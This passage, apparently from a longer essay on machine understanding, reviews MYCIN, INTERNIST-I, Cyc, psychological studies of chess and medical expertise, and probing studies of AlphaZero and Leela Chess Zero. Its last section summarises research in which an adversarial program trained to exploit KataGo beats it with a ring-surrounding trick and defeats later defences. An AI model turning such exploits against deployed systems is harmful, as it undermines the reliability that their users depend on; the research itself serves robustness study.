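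The study left out much of a doctor's work. Someone had already examined each patient, ordered tests and decided what to put in the summary. The human prescribers had to rely on the same summary as MYCIN, which made the comparison fair but kept them from using some of their skills. The evaluators judged only the choice of drugs, by comparing it with what they would have done themselves. Anyone who defines understanding by ability has good reason to say that MYCIN understood which drugs to choose for a patient described in this way, but the results provide little evidence about whether it understood meningitis.

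### Cholera and common sense

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example of what MYCIN lacked. If someone tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

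It would be unfair to treat this like a wrong answer about meningitis, because MYCIN was built to choose drugs for meningitis and blood infections and had no way to recommend fluids. McCarthy grants that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too. Still, a meningitis specialist asked the same question would say that cholera was outside her field, or ask what was being done about fluids. MYCIN could detect some simple cases outside its field, but here it gave advice as usual.

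McCarthy called programs like MYCIN brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limits. He traced the problem to what MYCIN could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. MYCIN collected many facts about each patient but never compared one patient with another, so it would have been difficult to make it learn from experience. If a physician entered the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified only after MYCIN was finished, the program returned "unrecognized response".

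McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient consisted of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted this, even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Its builders had added the rule to stop it asking pointless questions about pregnancy, and the rule did this well. Anyone who knew what pregnancy was would also have used that fact about men to reject the sample.

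McCarthy made a similar point about rules in general in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture. People who know that things often make a noise when they collide can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they have heard. A production rule, by contrast, contains a fact only as part of one particular procedure. MYCIN could therefore recommend penicillin but couldn't answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied its rules had considered the drugs' effects, but the rules contained only the resulting recommendations.

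McCarthy tentatively proposed testing understanding by whether one can deduce answers from facts and general laws. By that test, MYCIN understood something about choosing antibiotics but almost nothing about cholera.

He did not think this made the program useless. When an audience member pressed him on this in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he answered that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. A narrow program can do without common sense if its user has it and knows what the program leaves out.

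### What Clancey could not teach

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, was puzzled by one of the program's rules, which advised against giving tetracycline to young children. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He wondered how MYCIN could understand the rule, and whether it could be reasoning at all if it didn't.

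The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes his program, GUIDON, which gave a student a patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports and had her play the consultant, asking for more information and proposing diagnoses. GUIDON compared her questions with those MYCIN had asked about the same patient, and her conclusions with those MYCIN had reached from the same facts. It then pointed out lines of reasoning she had missed. The rules turned out not to be good enough to teach from, though the team had assumed that rules good enough to solve cases would be.

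MYCIN already had a way to explain itself. Whenever it asked a question, the physician could type WHY. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces an exchange about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN has asked whether he is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times, and MYCIN gives these reasons:

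1. It wants to know whether his immune system is suppressed. If he is not a compromised host, then it definitely isn't.
2. It wants to know whether he has received corticosteroids, drugs that suppress the immune system. If his immune system is not suppressed, then he definitely hasn't.
3. It wants to know which organisms are causing his meningitis. If the meningitis is bacterial and he is taking corticosteroids, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria.

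The physician then answers no. If she later types HOW to ask how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids, it lists the rule it used and the question she answered.

These answers accurately show the steps the program took, which is more than people can usually do when they explain their own thinking. But they don't explain why steroids should have anything to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this, and Clancey notes that its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A doctor would also normally ask about steroids to find out whether the patient's defences were weak, but MYCIN oddly did the reverse. To answer its question about his defences, the physician probably had to think about steroids herself.

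MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions either. When several rules applied to the same issue, it tried them in the order people had entered them, so copying that order would not have taught a student how to approach a patient.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to anyone under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. Someone who knows this reason can also explain why an older child's teeth are stained, and can see that a doctor should break the rule if a child is likely to die without the drug. She couldn't judge when to break it if she knew only the rule, because she wouldn't know whether the danger was stained teeth or death.

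MYCIN's rules generally left out the reasons behind them. Some rules recorded causes, such as streptomycin making people deaf. Others recorded correlations, such as outbreaks of one kind of meningitis being more common in crowded housing. MYCIN treated both as links of a certain strength. A doctor needs to tell them apart, because stopping streptomycin may save a patient's hearing, but moving a patient out of crowded housing will not cure his meningitis. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for treating one dangerous infection with carbenicillin and another type of antibiotic. The rule did not mention that the two drugs strengthen each other.

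When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling thoughts they had had while treating patients. Most causes are the same from one patient to the next, so doctors don't need to go through them each time. Some of the explanations that doctors do remember are wrong. Teachers had long told students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited the explanation, but the sign was still reliable.

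MYCIN's lack of causal reasoning therefore sets it apart from a specialist mainly in unusual cases. Clancey describes a physician who finds a bacterium in a patient's heart that normally lives in the mouth. She wonders how it got there and asks whether he has recently had dental work. After reaching a diagnosis, she also uses what she knows about causes to check that it makes sense. MYCIN could ask about dental work only if someone had already written a rule for it. Ten cases like the ones its experts had thought about could not reveal this difference, just as a chess puzzle could not show why a computer had sacrificed its knight until Deeg moved the pieces.

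In 1993, Clancey recalled with embarrassment that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". This is close to Searle's view of symbols, but Clancey reached it by trying to teach from the rules. His evidence leaves open whether a program with better rules might understand medicine.

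### INTERNIST-I and the rest of internal medicine

MYCIN's builders had chosen a small field, but at the University of Pittsburgh the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of internal medicine. Their program, INTERNIST-I, had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that go with the disease and gave each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often people with the disease have it. The two can be very different. For example, most people with flu have a fever, but a fever is only weak evidence of flu.

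The program scored each disease by adding points for the findings it explained. It subtracted points for findings the disease should have produced but hadn't, and for important findings it left unexplained. It compared the leading disease with others that could account for much the same findings, and prompted the user for information to decide between them. Once it had selected one, it removed the findings that disease explained and started again with the rest, because many patients have several diseases at once.

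In 1982, Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers published a test of the diagnostic program INTERNIST-I in The New England Journal of Medicine. They used 19 difficult cases that the journal had printed as exercises, with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-I found 25 of the 43. The clinicians at the hospital that had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal found 35. Miller, Pople and Myers concluded that the program was not reliable enough to use on patients.

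Their reasons for INTERNIST-I's failures resemble Clancey's complaints about MYCIN. The program couldn't reason about anatomy, so it couldn't use the fact that two damaged organs lie next to each other. It couldn't reason about time, so it had trouble with the order in which symptoms appeared. It sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and it couldn't explain its conclusions. These weaknesses matter a great deal when a patient has several diseases, because the doctor has to work out which disease caused which problem.

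The test also makes MYCIN's result easier to interpret. Both programs worked from associations between findings and diseases. MYCIN matched specialists on ten cases from a field its designers had chosen partly because it suited this method, but the other program did not match the best diagnosticians across internal medicine. The comparison is rough, since the programs differed in other ways and the two tests used different standards. But it suggests that the lack of causal knowledge weakened the programs' answers as well as their explanations.

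### Causal models and Cyc

One proposed solution was to give programs knowledge of how diseases produce their effects. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ramesh Patil, Peter Szolovits and William Schwartz built a program that diagnosed disturbances in the acidity and salts of the blood. In one of their examples, a patient has severe diarrhoea from a salmonella infection. The program represented how diarrhoea drains the body of certain salts and how losing them makes the blood more acidic, which is the kind of knowledge MYCIN lacked when it gave advice on cholera. It also tracked amounts, so it could look for a second cause if the blood was more acidic than the diarrhoea could explain.

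William Swartout, also at MIT, worked on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. His system generated the program from a description of the relevant causes and effects, and recorded how it did so. Using this record, the program could explain that it lowered the dose for patients with high calcium because calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm, whereas MYCIN could have printed only the rule for lowering the dose.

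Clancey tried something similar with MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He wrote a program that restated each one as part of a story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program's explanation was that organisms from the throat and mouth can get into an alcoholic's lungs, and that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection. But he found that MYCIN shouldn't diagnose patients by going through these steps, because a doctor usually can't observe how an organism travelled through the body, and often works it out only after making the diagnosis. Causal knowledge was more useful for explaining and checking a diagnosis than for making it.

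The causal programs had a model of their subject, which MYCIN lacked, and they deserve more credit than MYCIN if understanding requires such a model. But they were even narrower than MYCIN, because someone had to work out the causes in detail for each small area. In the 1980s, INTERNIST-I's developers Miller and Myers instead turned its disease profiles into Quick Medical Reference, a reference program that physicians could consult while making the diagnosis themselves.

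Douglas Lenat, who had written AM, thought that the main thing these programs lacked was knowledge from outside medicine. He said that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty old car had measles, because its rules didn't include the fact that cars can't catch diseases. In 1984, he started Cyc, a project to write down the common-sense knowledge that people never bother to state, such as that dead people stay dead. Expert systems could then use this knowledge when their own rules didn't cover a case.

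Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994. Cyc could find a picture of men with surfboards when asked for one of people relaxing, which required connecting relaxing with what the caption described. It could also identify bread as a food. But Pratt's other simple questions showed that its knowledge was patchy. It had information on several causes of death, but starvation wasn't among them. After ten years of work on common sense, Cyc still had a gap much like the one McCarthy had found in MYCIN.

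One visit is not a systematic test, and the project continued for decades. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had some practical uses, such as helping Cleveland Clinic researchers search patient records. But it never became the common foundation that Lenat had wanted for other programs. Its history shows that common sense includes far more than Lenat first expected, and that a program can have a huge number of facts and still lack an obvious one, though it doesn't prove that people can't write common sense down. Adding facts also makes it harder to find the relevant ones, as Haugeland had argued.

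### What the physicians supplied

MYCIN's experts supplied its rules, and the people who worked with them supplied much of the structure. The team had to invent ways of describing samples taken at different times, decide which concepts to use, and test the rules on real cases until the advice looked right. When experts disagreed, one person decided what went into the program. The program could choose only from a built-in list of 120 organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the choice of task as one reason for MYCIN's success. The vocabulary was small, local experts were available, taking a few seconds to reason did no harm, and most cases had several acceptable answers.

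The team stopped work on MYCIN's medical rules in 1978, though students and other researchers kept improving the methods. No hospital ever used the program on its wards. Its builders had believed that physicians would want a program that gave good advice on a difficult problem, a belief they later called naive. The computers were too expensive, the field was too narrow, and few physicians wanted to type answers to 50 questions when they could telephone a specialist. Physicians also couldn't enter the fact they thought most important until the program asked for it.

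MYCIN would also have depended on the physician at the terminal for any link with the patient. She would have examined the patient, decided how far to trust the laboratory, and noticed if the advice made no sense. After the first test, some evaluators complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients by reading MYCIN's questions and the answers, and they wondered how the program could. During the second, one evaluator wrote that the computer did not have "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that judging this would require seeing the patient.

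## Do human experts do something different in kind?

In complaining that MYCIN did not sense how sick a patient was, the evaluator assumed that doctors do. McDermott and Dennett thought people make such claims too quickly, because nobody had ruled out that experts' brains work much like the programs. The Dreyfus brothers thought expertise is neither following rules nor searching, so a program could at best match experts' results. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on both claims, the earliest of them before any chess program existed.

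### How far experts look ahead

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong player himself, gave chess players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud until they had chosen a move. Shannon's example of a master who considered only 44 positions came from this work. Deep Blue, at its average speed in the 1997 match, examined about 23 billion in three minutes.

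De Groot also compared strong players with weaker ones. Chase and Simon (1973) report in *Perception in Chess* that he found no large difference in how far ahead the two groups looked or how many moves they considered, though masters perhaps considered fewer. But masters considered good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

Looking ahead may still be important. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complicated positions and concluded that skilled players search both more and deeper. The complexity of chess makes it hard to estimate a player's depth of search from her moves, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

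Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computer model to each player's moves. Like Shannon's program, the model scores positions by adding up features and looks ahead. It also omits a feature now and then, as a distracted person would. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. By the model's estimate, they were looking about one move further ahead by the last session and overlooking less. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, also used for chess ratings, which is enough to score about 63 per cent against one's earlier self. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of the points and better attention for 46. The model showed the same two changes in 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

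These depths are estimates from a model, and they fell when van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change, though the effect of practice remained. Five sessions of a simple game are also far less practice than a grandmaster has had. But the model predicted moderately well how long people thought and which squares they looked at, so it probably captures something of what they were doing. People planned further ahead with 20 seconds a move than with 5, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

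This gives Dennett some support. A program that scores positions and looks ahead predicted about 41 per cent of people's individual moves, and observers trying to tell its games from human ones were right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the same research also helps answer McDermott, who had asked how anyone knows that grandmasters don't search millions of positions without noticing. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the fitted model extended its search 636 times on average. With at most 36 squares to consider each time, that is no more than about 23,000 positions. People aren't aware of considering nearly that many, but Deep Blue examined about a million times as many in three minutes.

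Human mistakes are also evidence against a vast hidden search. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes an experiment in which people looked for winning moves in similar games and could try out moves on a spare board first. They tried few moves and concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible. This saved effort but made them miss the opponent's winning moves. Alpha-beta pruning never causes such oversights. If people's brains were checking millions of positions, it would be hard to explain why they overlook a win that a very small search would find.

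### What a master sees in five seconds

A player who considers few moves needs the right ones to occur to her. De Groot found a clue to how this happens by showing players a position for five seconds or less and asking them to set it up from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They thank Berliner, the critic of search-based chess programs, for "his masterful performance as a subject". They also tested the players on boards with randomly placed pieces. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

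| Position | Master | Good amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24 to 26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12 to 15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle-game board | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master did worse than de Groot's masters on positions from real games. He complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others came from the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions he got 81 per cent of the pieces right, against 49 per cent for the amateur and 33 per cent for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games, but this made almost no difference to his score.

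The master lost his advantage on random boards, so he could not simply have had a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember pieces in groups, which they called chunks. If a person can hold about five chunks in memory and a master recalls more than 20 pieces, each of his chunks must contain four or five pieces. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Players usually placed pieces less than two seconds apart until they glanced back at the original. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more in the memory test as a sign of a new chunk.

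Textbooks repeated the 1973 result for random boards for more than twenty years, although it came from only three people. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 such experiments. The strongest players remembered more than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. If skill made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. But the advantage is small. A player rated 400 Elo points higher, the gap between a master and a decent club player, remembers about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one.

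The corrected finding, that masters recall even random positions better than weaker players do, supports the theory of chunks, because a few familiar groups of pieces will turn up by chance on a random board and a master knows more groups. Gobet and Simon had a computer program learn chunks from real games, and the more it had learned, the better it recalled random positions. Masters may also know the board itself better, since they are quicker to say whether a given square is black or white.

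Simon and the Dreyfus brothers agreed more about what expertise is like than their arguments suggest. Chase and Simon wrote that it is "no mistake of language" for a master to say that he sees the right move, and that fast, unconscious perception takes over from slow reasoning. The Dreyfuses said much the same about experts. They disagreed with Simon about what makes this possible. The memory experiments slightly favour Simon, because a program that stores patterns behaves as people do. But the program only had to remember positions, and the brothers' claim was about choosing moves.

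### Chess without time to think

If an expert can simply see the move, she should play well even when she has no time to calculate. The Dreyfus brothers tested this and described the result in *Mind over Machine*. Julio Kaplan, an international master, had five seconds for each move against a slightly weaker master. As he played, he had to add up numbers that he heard about once a second. He more than held his own over a series of games, and the brothers took this to show that he could play fluently with his analytical mind almost fully occupied.

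The demonstration makes it hard to believe that strong players have to reason consciously to find every good move, but it can't support much more. It involved one player, and there was no matching series in which Kaplan played without adding, so nobody can tell how much the adding weakened his play. Arithmetic also may not occupy the abilities a player needs to look ahead. Saariluoma and Kalakoski (1998) found that chess players did worse when they had to count the corners of block letters, which occupies the visual imagination. Keeping Kaplan's conscious mind busy also would not have stopped an unconscious search.

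In Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, Stuart Dreyfus says he and his brother did not mean that experts never search, though critics have sometimes read them that way. He points out that their best-known statement, that experts do what normally works, begins with the condition that things are going normally. On his account, a master who senses an opportunity may calculate, but does so "in the service of intuition" and judges the resulting positions by intuition. Dreyfus also cites his earlier argument that calculation can't be crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. By "expert" he presumably meant the highest of his own five stages, not the American chess grade just below master, which would imply that masters play worse at that speed.

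Kasparov's matches against national teams give a better measure of what a player loses by hurrying. He played several opponents at once, so he had less time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating of 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. Gobet and Simon made this comparison in another 1996 paper and considered the drop slight. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) replied that a drop of that size would have put the world's best player in about 60th place. Both descriptions are fair. By the Elo formula, the unhurried Kasparov would score about 65 per cent against the hurried one. With less time, he kept most of his advantage over ordinary players but lost much of his lead over other grandmasters.

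Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, had far more data on ordinary players. They picked two positions that had each come up thousands of times in online games with time limits of one to fifteen minutes per player. In one position, the chess program Stockfish chose the same move whether it looked one step ahead or fifteen. In the other, looking further led it to a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Extra time made no difference to the quality of people's moves in the first position. In the second, weaker players chose much better moves when they had more time. Stronger players' moves also improved, though they were already quite good in one-minute games.

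Two positions are too few to generalize from, and in positions this common some players may have been remembering earlier games. Speed chess also doesn't remove calculation completely. Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues from players' reports and two small studies of her own that people deliberate consciously even in one-minute games. If she is right, the skill players keep in fast games is not pure intuition. Gobet's conclusion in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, fits this evidence better than an account based on either alone. Intuition and search probably help each other. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were also better at remembering the features that matter in the game, and suggested that people who take in a position quickly can examine more positions in the same time.

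### From one patient to the next

The best-known early study of how doctors reach a diagnosis is *Medical Problem Solving* by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka (1978). They had physicians question actors who played patients, and recorded how the physicians reasoned. The physicians formed a few hypotheses within minutes, usually about four or five, before they had collected all the facts, and used these hypotheses to decide what to ask next. INTERNIST-I similarly compared a few leading diseases, whereas MYCIN worked through everything its rules called for.

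Elstein and his colleagues included in their study physicians whom other doctors had named as outstanding diagnosticians. They could not find a method that set these physicians apart from the rest. A doctor's success on one case also did not predict her success on the next very well, because her performance depended on what she knew about the disease.

Part of this unevenness may be chance, since each doctor saw only a few cases. But if the pattern is even roughly right, the doctors' skill came less from a general ability to diagnose than from knowing a lot about particular illnesses. This fits what builders of expert systems had always said, that knowledge matters more than method. It also fits the Dreyfus brothers' view that expertise consists of special cases. It is a problem only for someone who contrasts a patchy, narrow program with a human expert who is equally good across a whole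 field.

### What experts can report

Much of this evidence depends on what people say about their own thinking, and Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to distrust such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason. When Nisbett and Wilson asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

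They concluded that when people explain why they did something, they often work out a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. Clancey had found something similar when he asked physicians to justify their rules. This weakens the Dreyfus brothers' appeal to what experts notice about their own skill. It equally weakens any argument that relies on the rules experts say they follow.

De Groot's results are less open to this objection because he asked players to say which moves they were considering as they considered them, and people are better at this than at explaining why a move occurred to them. Even so, a good deal of players' thinking happens outside awareness. In *Playing chess unconsciously*, experts had to say whether a position showed a check. They answered faster when a position shown just before, too briefly to notice, had the same answer. Novices did not, and neither did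 experts when the positions were simpler but unusual. The experts had evidently recognised familiar patterns without knowing that they had seen anything.

### Which differences are real

Dennett was right that people search and prune, but by 2007 there was already good evidence, and not only from introspection, that Kasparov did far less of it than Deep Blue. Masters also use patterns differently. Deep Blue used patterns to score positions that its search had reached, while a master also uses them to find moves to look at. Neither difference shows that human skill is beyond any program, because a program can store patterns and use them to propose moves, as Berliner had wanted.

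The claims that experts' brains follow no rules, even unconsciously, and that experts carry out something like Deep Blue's search without noticing are both still assumptions. Experts can report only part of how they think, and people on both sides have explained the rest with the theory they already held.

A chess master's skill is also quite narrow. In tests from the 1920s that Gobet and Simon describe, masters had better memories than other people only for chess material. When Gobet and Simon showed players mirror images of real positions, the players recalled them less well than the originals, so they seem to have learned particular pieces on particular squares. But a master can also learn a new game from an explanation and start playing it the same afternoon, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have had to design new chips.

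The other large difference is in explanation. Nisbett and Wilson found that people are unreliable about the causes of their own choices, but people can still give good reasons for a conclusion. A doctor may be wrong about what made her think of tetracycline and still explain correctly why it stains a child's teeth. Clancey found that MYCIN could accurately list the rules it had used but could not explain why those rules were justified.

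## Do programs that learn their own concepts change the verdict?

People built the concept of an open file into Deep Blue and the concept of a weakened patient into MYCIN, so critics can say that any understanding behind the programs' answers belonged to their makers. This is harder to say of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

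AlphaZero combines a search with a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose numerical settings change during training. The network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses both to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusts the settings to bring the guesses closer to the search's choices, and it also brings the estimates closer to the actual results. Better guesses then improve the next search. The settings start out random, so the first games are nearly random. People supply the board, the rules and the aim, but no piece values or advice about rooks.

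### Reading a concept from a network

Anyone with Deep Blue's design could look up how it scored an open file, but AlphaZero's network has no such entry. For each position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, none of which is labeled with a meaning. To find out whether the activations contain a concept, researchers train a much simpler program called a probe.

Suppose the concept is that a player can capture the enemy queen. The researchers collect positions where this is true and others where it is false, and record the activations for each. They look for a weighted sum of the activations that is positive in the first group and negative in the second. If a layer had only two activations, the probe might subtract the second from the first. Activations of 3 and 1 would give 2, meaning yes, and activations of 1 and 2 would give −1, meaning no. The probe succeeds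 if the same weights also work on positions the researchers did not use to choose them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used positions from 100,000 human games to test whether probes could predict chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from the hand-written scoring formula of the chess program Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. Probes on the tenth layer of a trained network scored above 0.75 at predicting Stockfish's overall score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, they could hardly predict it. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable.

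A probe might compute a concept itself rather than read it from the network, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the positions. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the positions, which means that the network had already partly computed them. The probes' errors were also informative. In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search accounts for them.

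A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Children's shoe sizes predict how well they read, but only because older children have bigger feet and read better. A probe may likewise have found something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals correlations, not causes. Showing that the network uses the concept requires changing the activations and checking whether its moves change as expected. This is difficult in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

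### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found patterns of activations in AlphaZero's network that went with known strategic ideas, such as vacating a square for another piece, and made each pattern slightly stronger. The network then solved more puzzles that called for those ideas, and the gains were largest for the patterns that had identified their concepts most reliably. The network was therefore using at least some of these patterns.

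The researchers then looked for ideas that people did not have. They kept only patterns that contained something missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Their scores on the new puzzles were higher than on the first, rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

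The tests were small, with 12 puzzles each, or 16 for the last player, whose gain was a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without studying AlphaZero's calculations. Answers were also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. The players' comments are more persuasive. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would chase it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the area around Black's king, and in one line this allowed White to give up the queen for lasting pressure. The grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what the pawn's new position made possible.

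The grandmaster supplied the explanation for AlphaZero's moves. Players had similarly learned from Deep Blue's games without concluding that it could teach. But AlphaZero's makers did not come up with the idea behind the bishop move and could not have told the grandmasters about it in advance, so the complaint that a program only returns what people put into it does not fit this case.

### Looking ahead without a search

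Leela Chess Zero is a public project based on AlphaZero's design. Its network plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess even without search, choosing each move in a single pass. From the outside, this looks like the Dreyfus brothers' expert, who sees the move without calculating.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network does some calculation of future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network calculates this sequence, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

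Leela's network has separate activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test this directly. They made a small change to the position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into Leela's calculation for the original one. Doing this for the square of the player's next move, such as h4, typically reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square they had changed and the square of the first move, the next most important square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also predict where the player's next move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random settings.

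This is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead and uses the result. Jenner and colleagues note that they chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, could not describe the procedure in detail, and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and that it can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

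The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the replacement was usually a quiet move. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network estimated a better result for the move it had dropped. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the later layers' preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

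These failures show that finding the right calculation inside a system is not enough to establish what the system will do, just as a student who has learned Newton's law may keep misapplying it. They don't show that Leela understands nothing, since a player who sees a winning sacrifice but loses her nerve still understands the position.

Deep Blue's builders programmed it to look ahead and to consider king safety, so nobody needed such experiments to find out whether it did. Changing the number for king safety would have changed its moves. If look-ahead and usable concepts are evidence that Leela understands some chess, they are also evidence that Deep Blue did. The difference is that Leela learned its concepts in training, while Deep Blue got them from its builders. But human players also get most of their ideas from other people, so anyone who thinks the origin matters has to say why.

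A good reason to treat learned concepts differently is that a system that formed a concept may be able to correct it. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's estimates depended mostly on material early in training, and that king safety and mobility became important only later. Deep Blue could not have made such a change without its engineers. But AlphaZero's settings normally stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn from a loss during a match any better than Deep Blue could.

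### A trap that people can see

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by AlphaZero's method, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program.

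Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surround KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo reacted too late to save the ring and lost a huge number of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs. A competent player would notice the danger from how few empty points the ring had left.

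KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

These results show that learned concepts can be brittle too. KataGo learned to judge whether a group is safe, and it still failed on rings. People often blame the brittleness of the early programs on concepts that programmers wrote by hand, such as MYCIN's rule about pregnancy, which covered only the use its builders had foreseen. Learning from millions of games lets a program handle far more cases than a list of rules would, but it does not ensure that the program has grasped the general concept.

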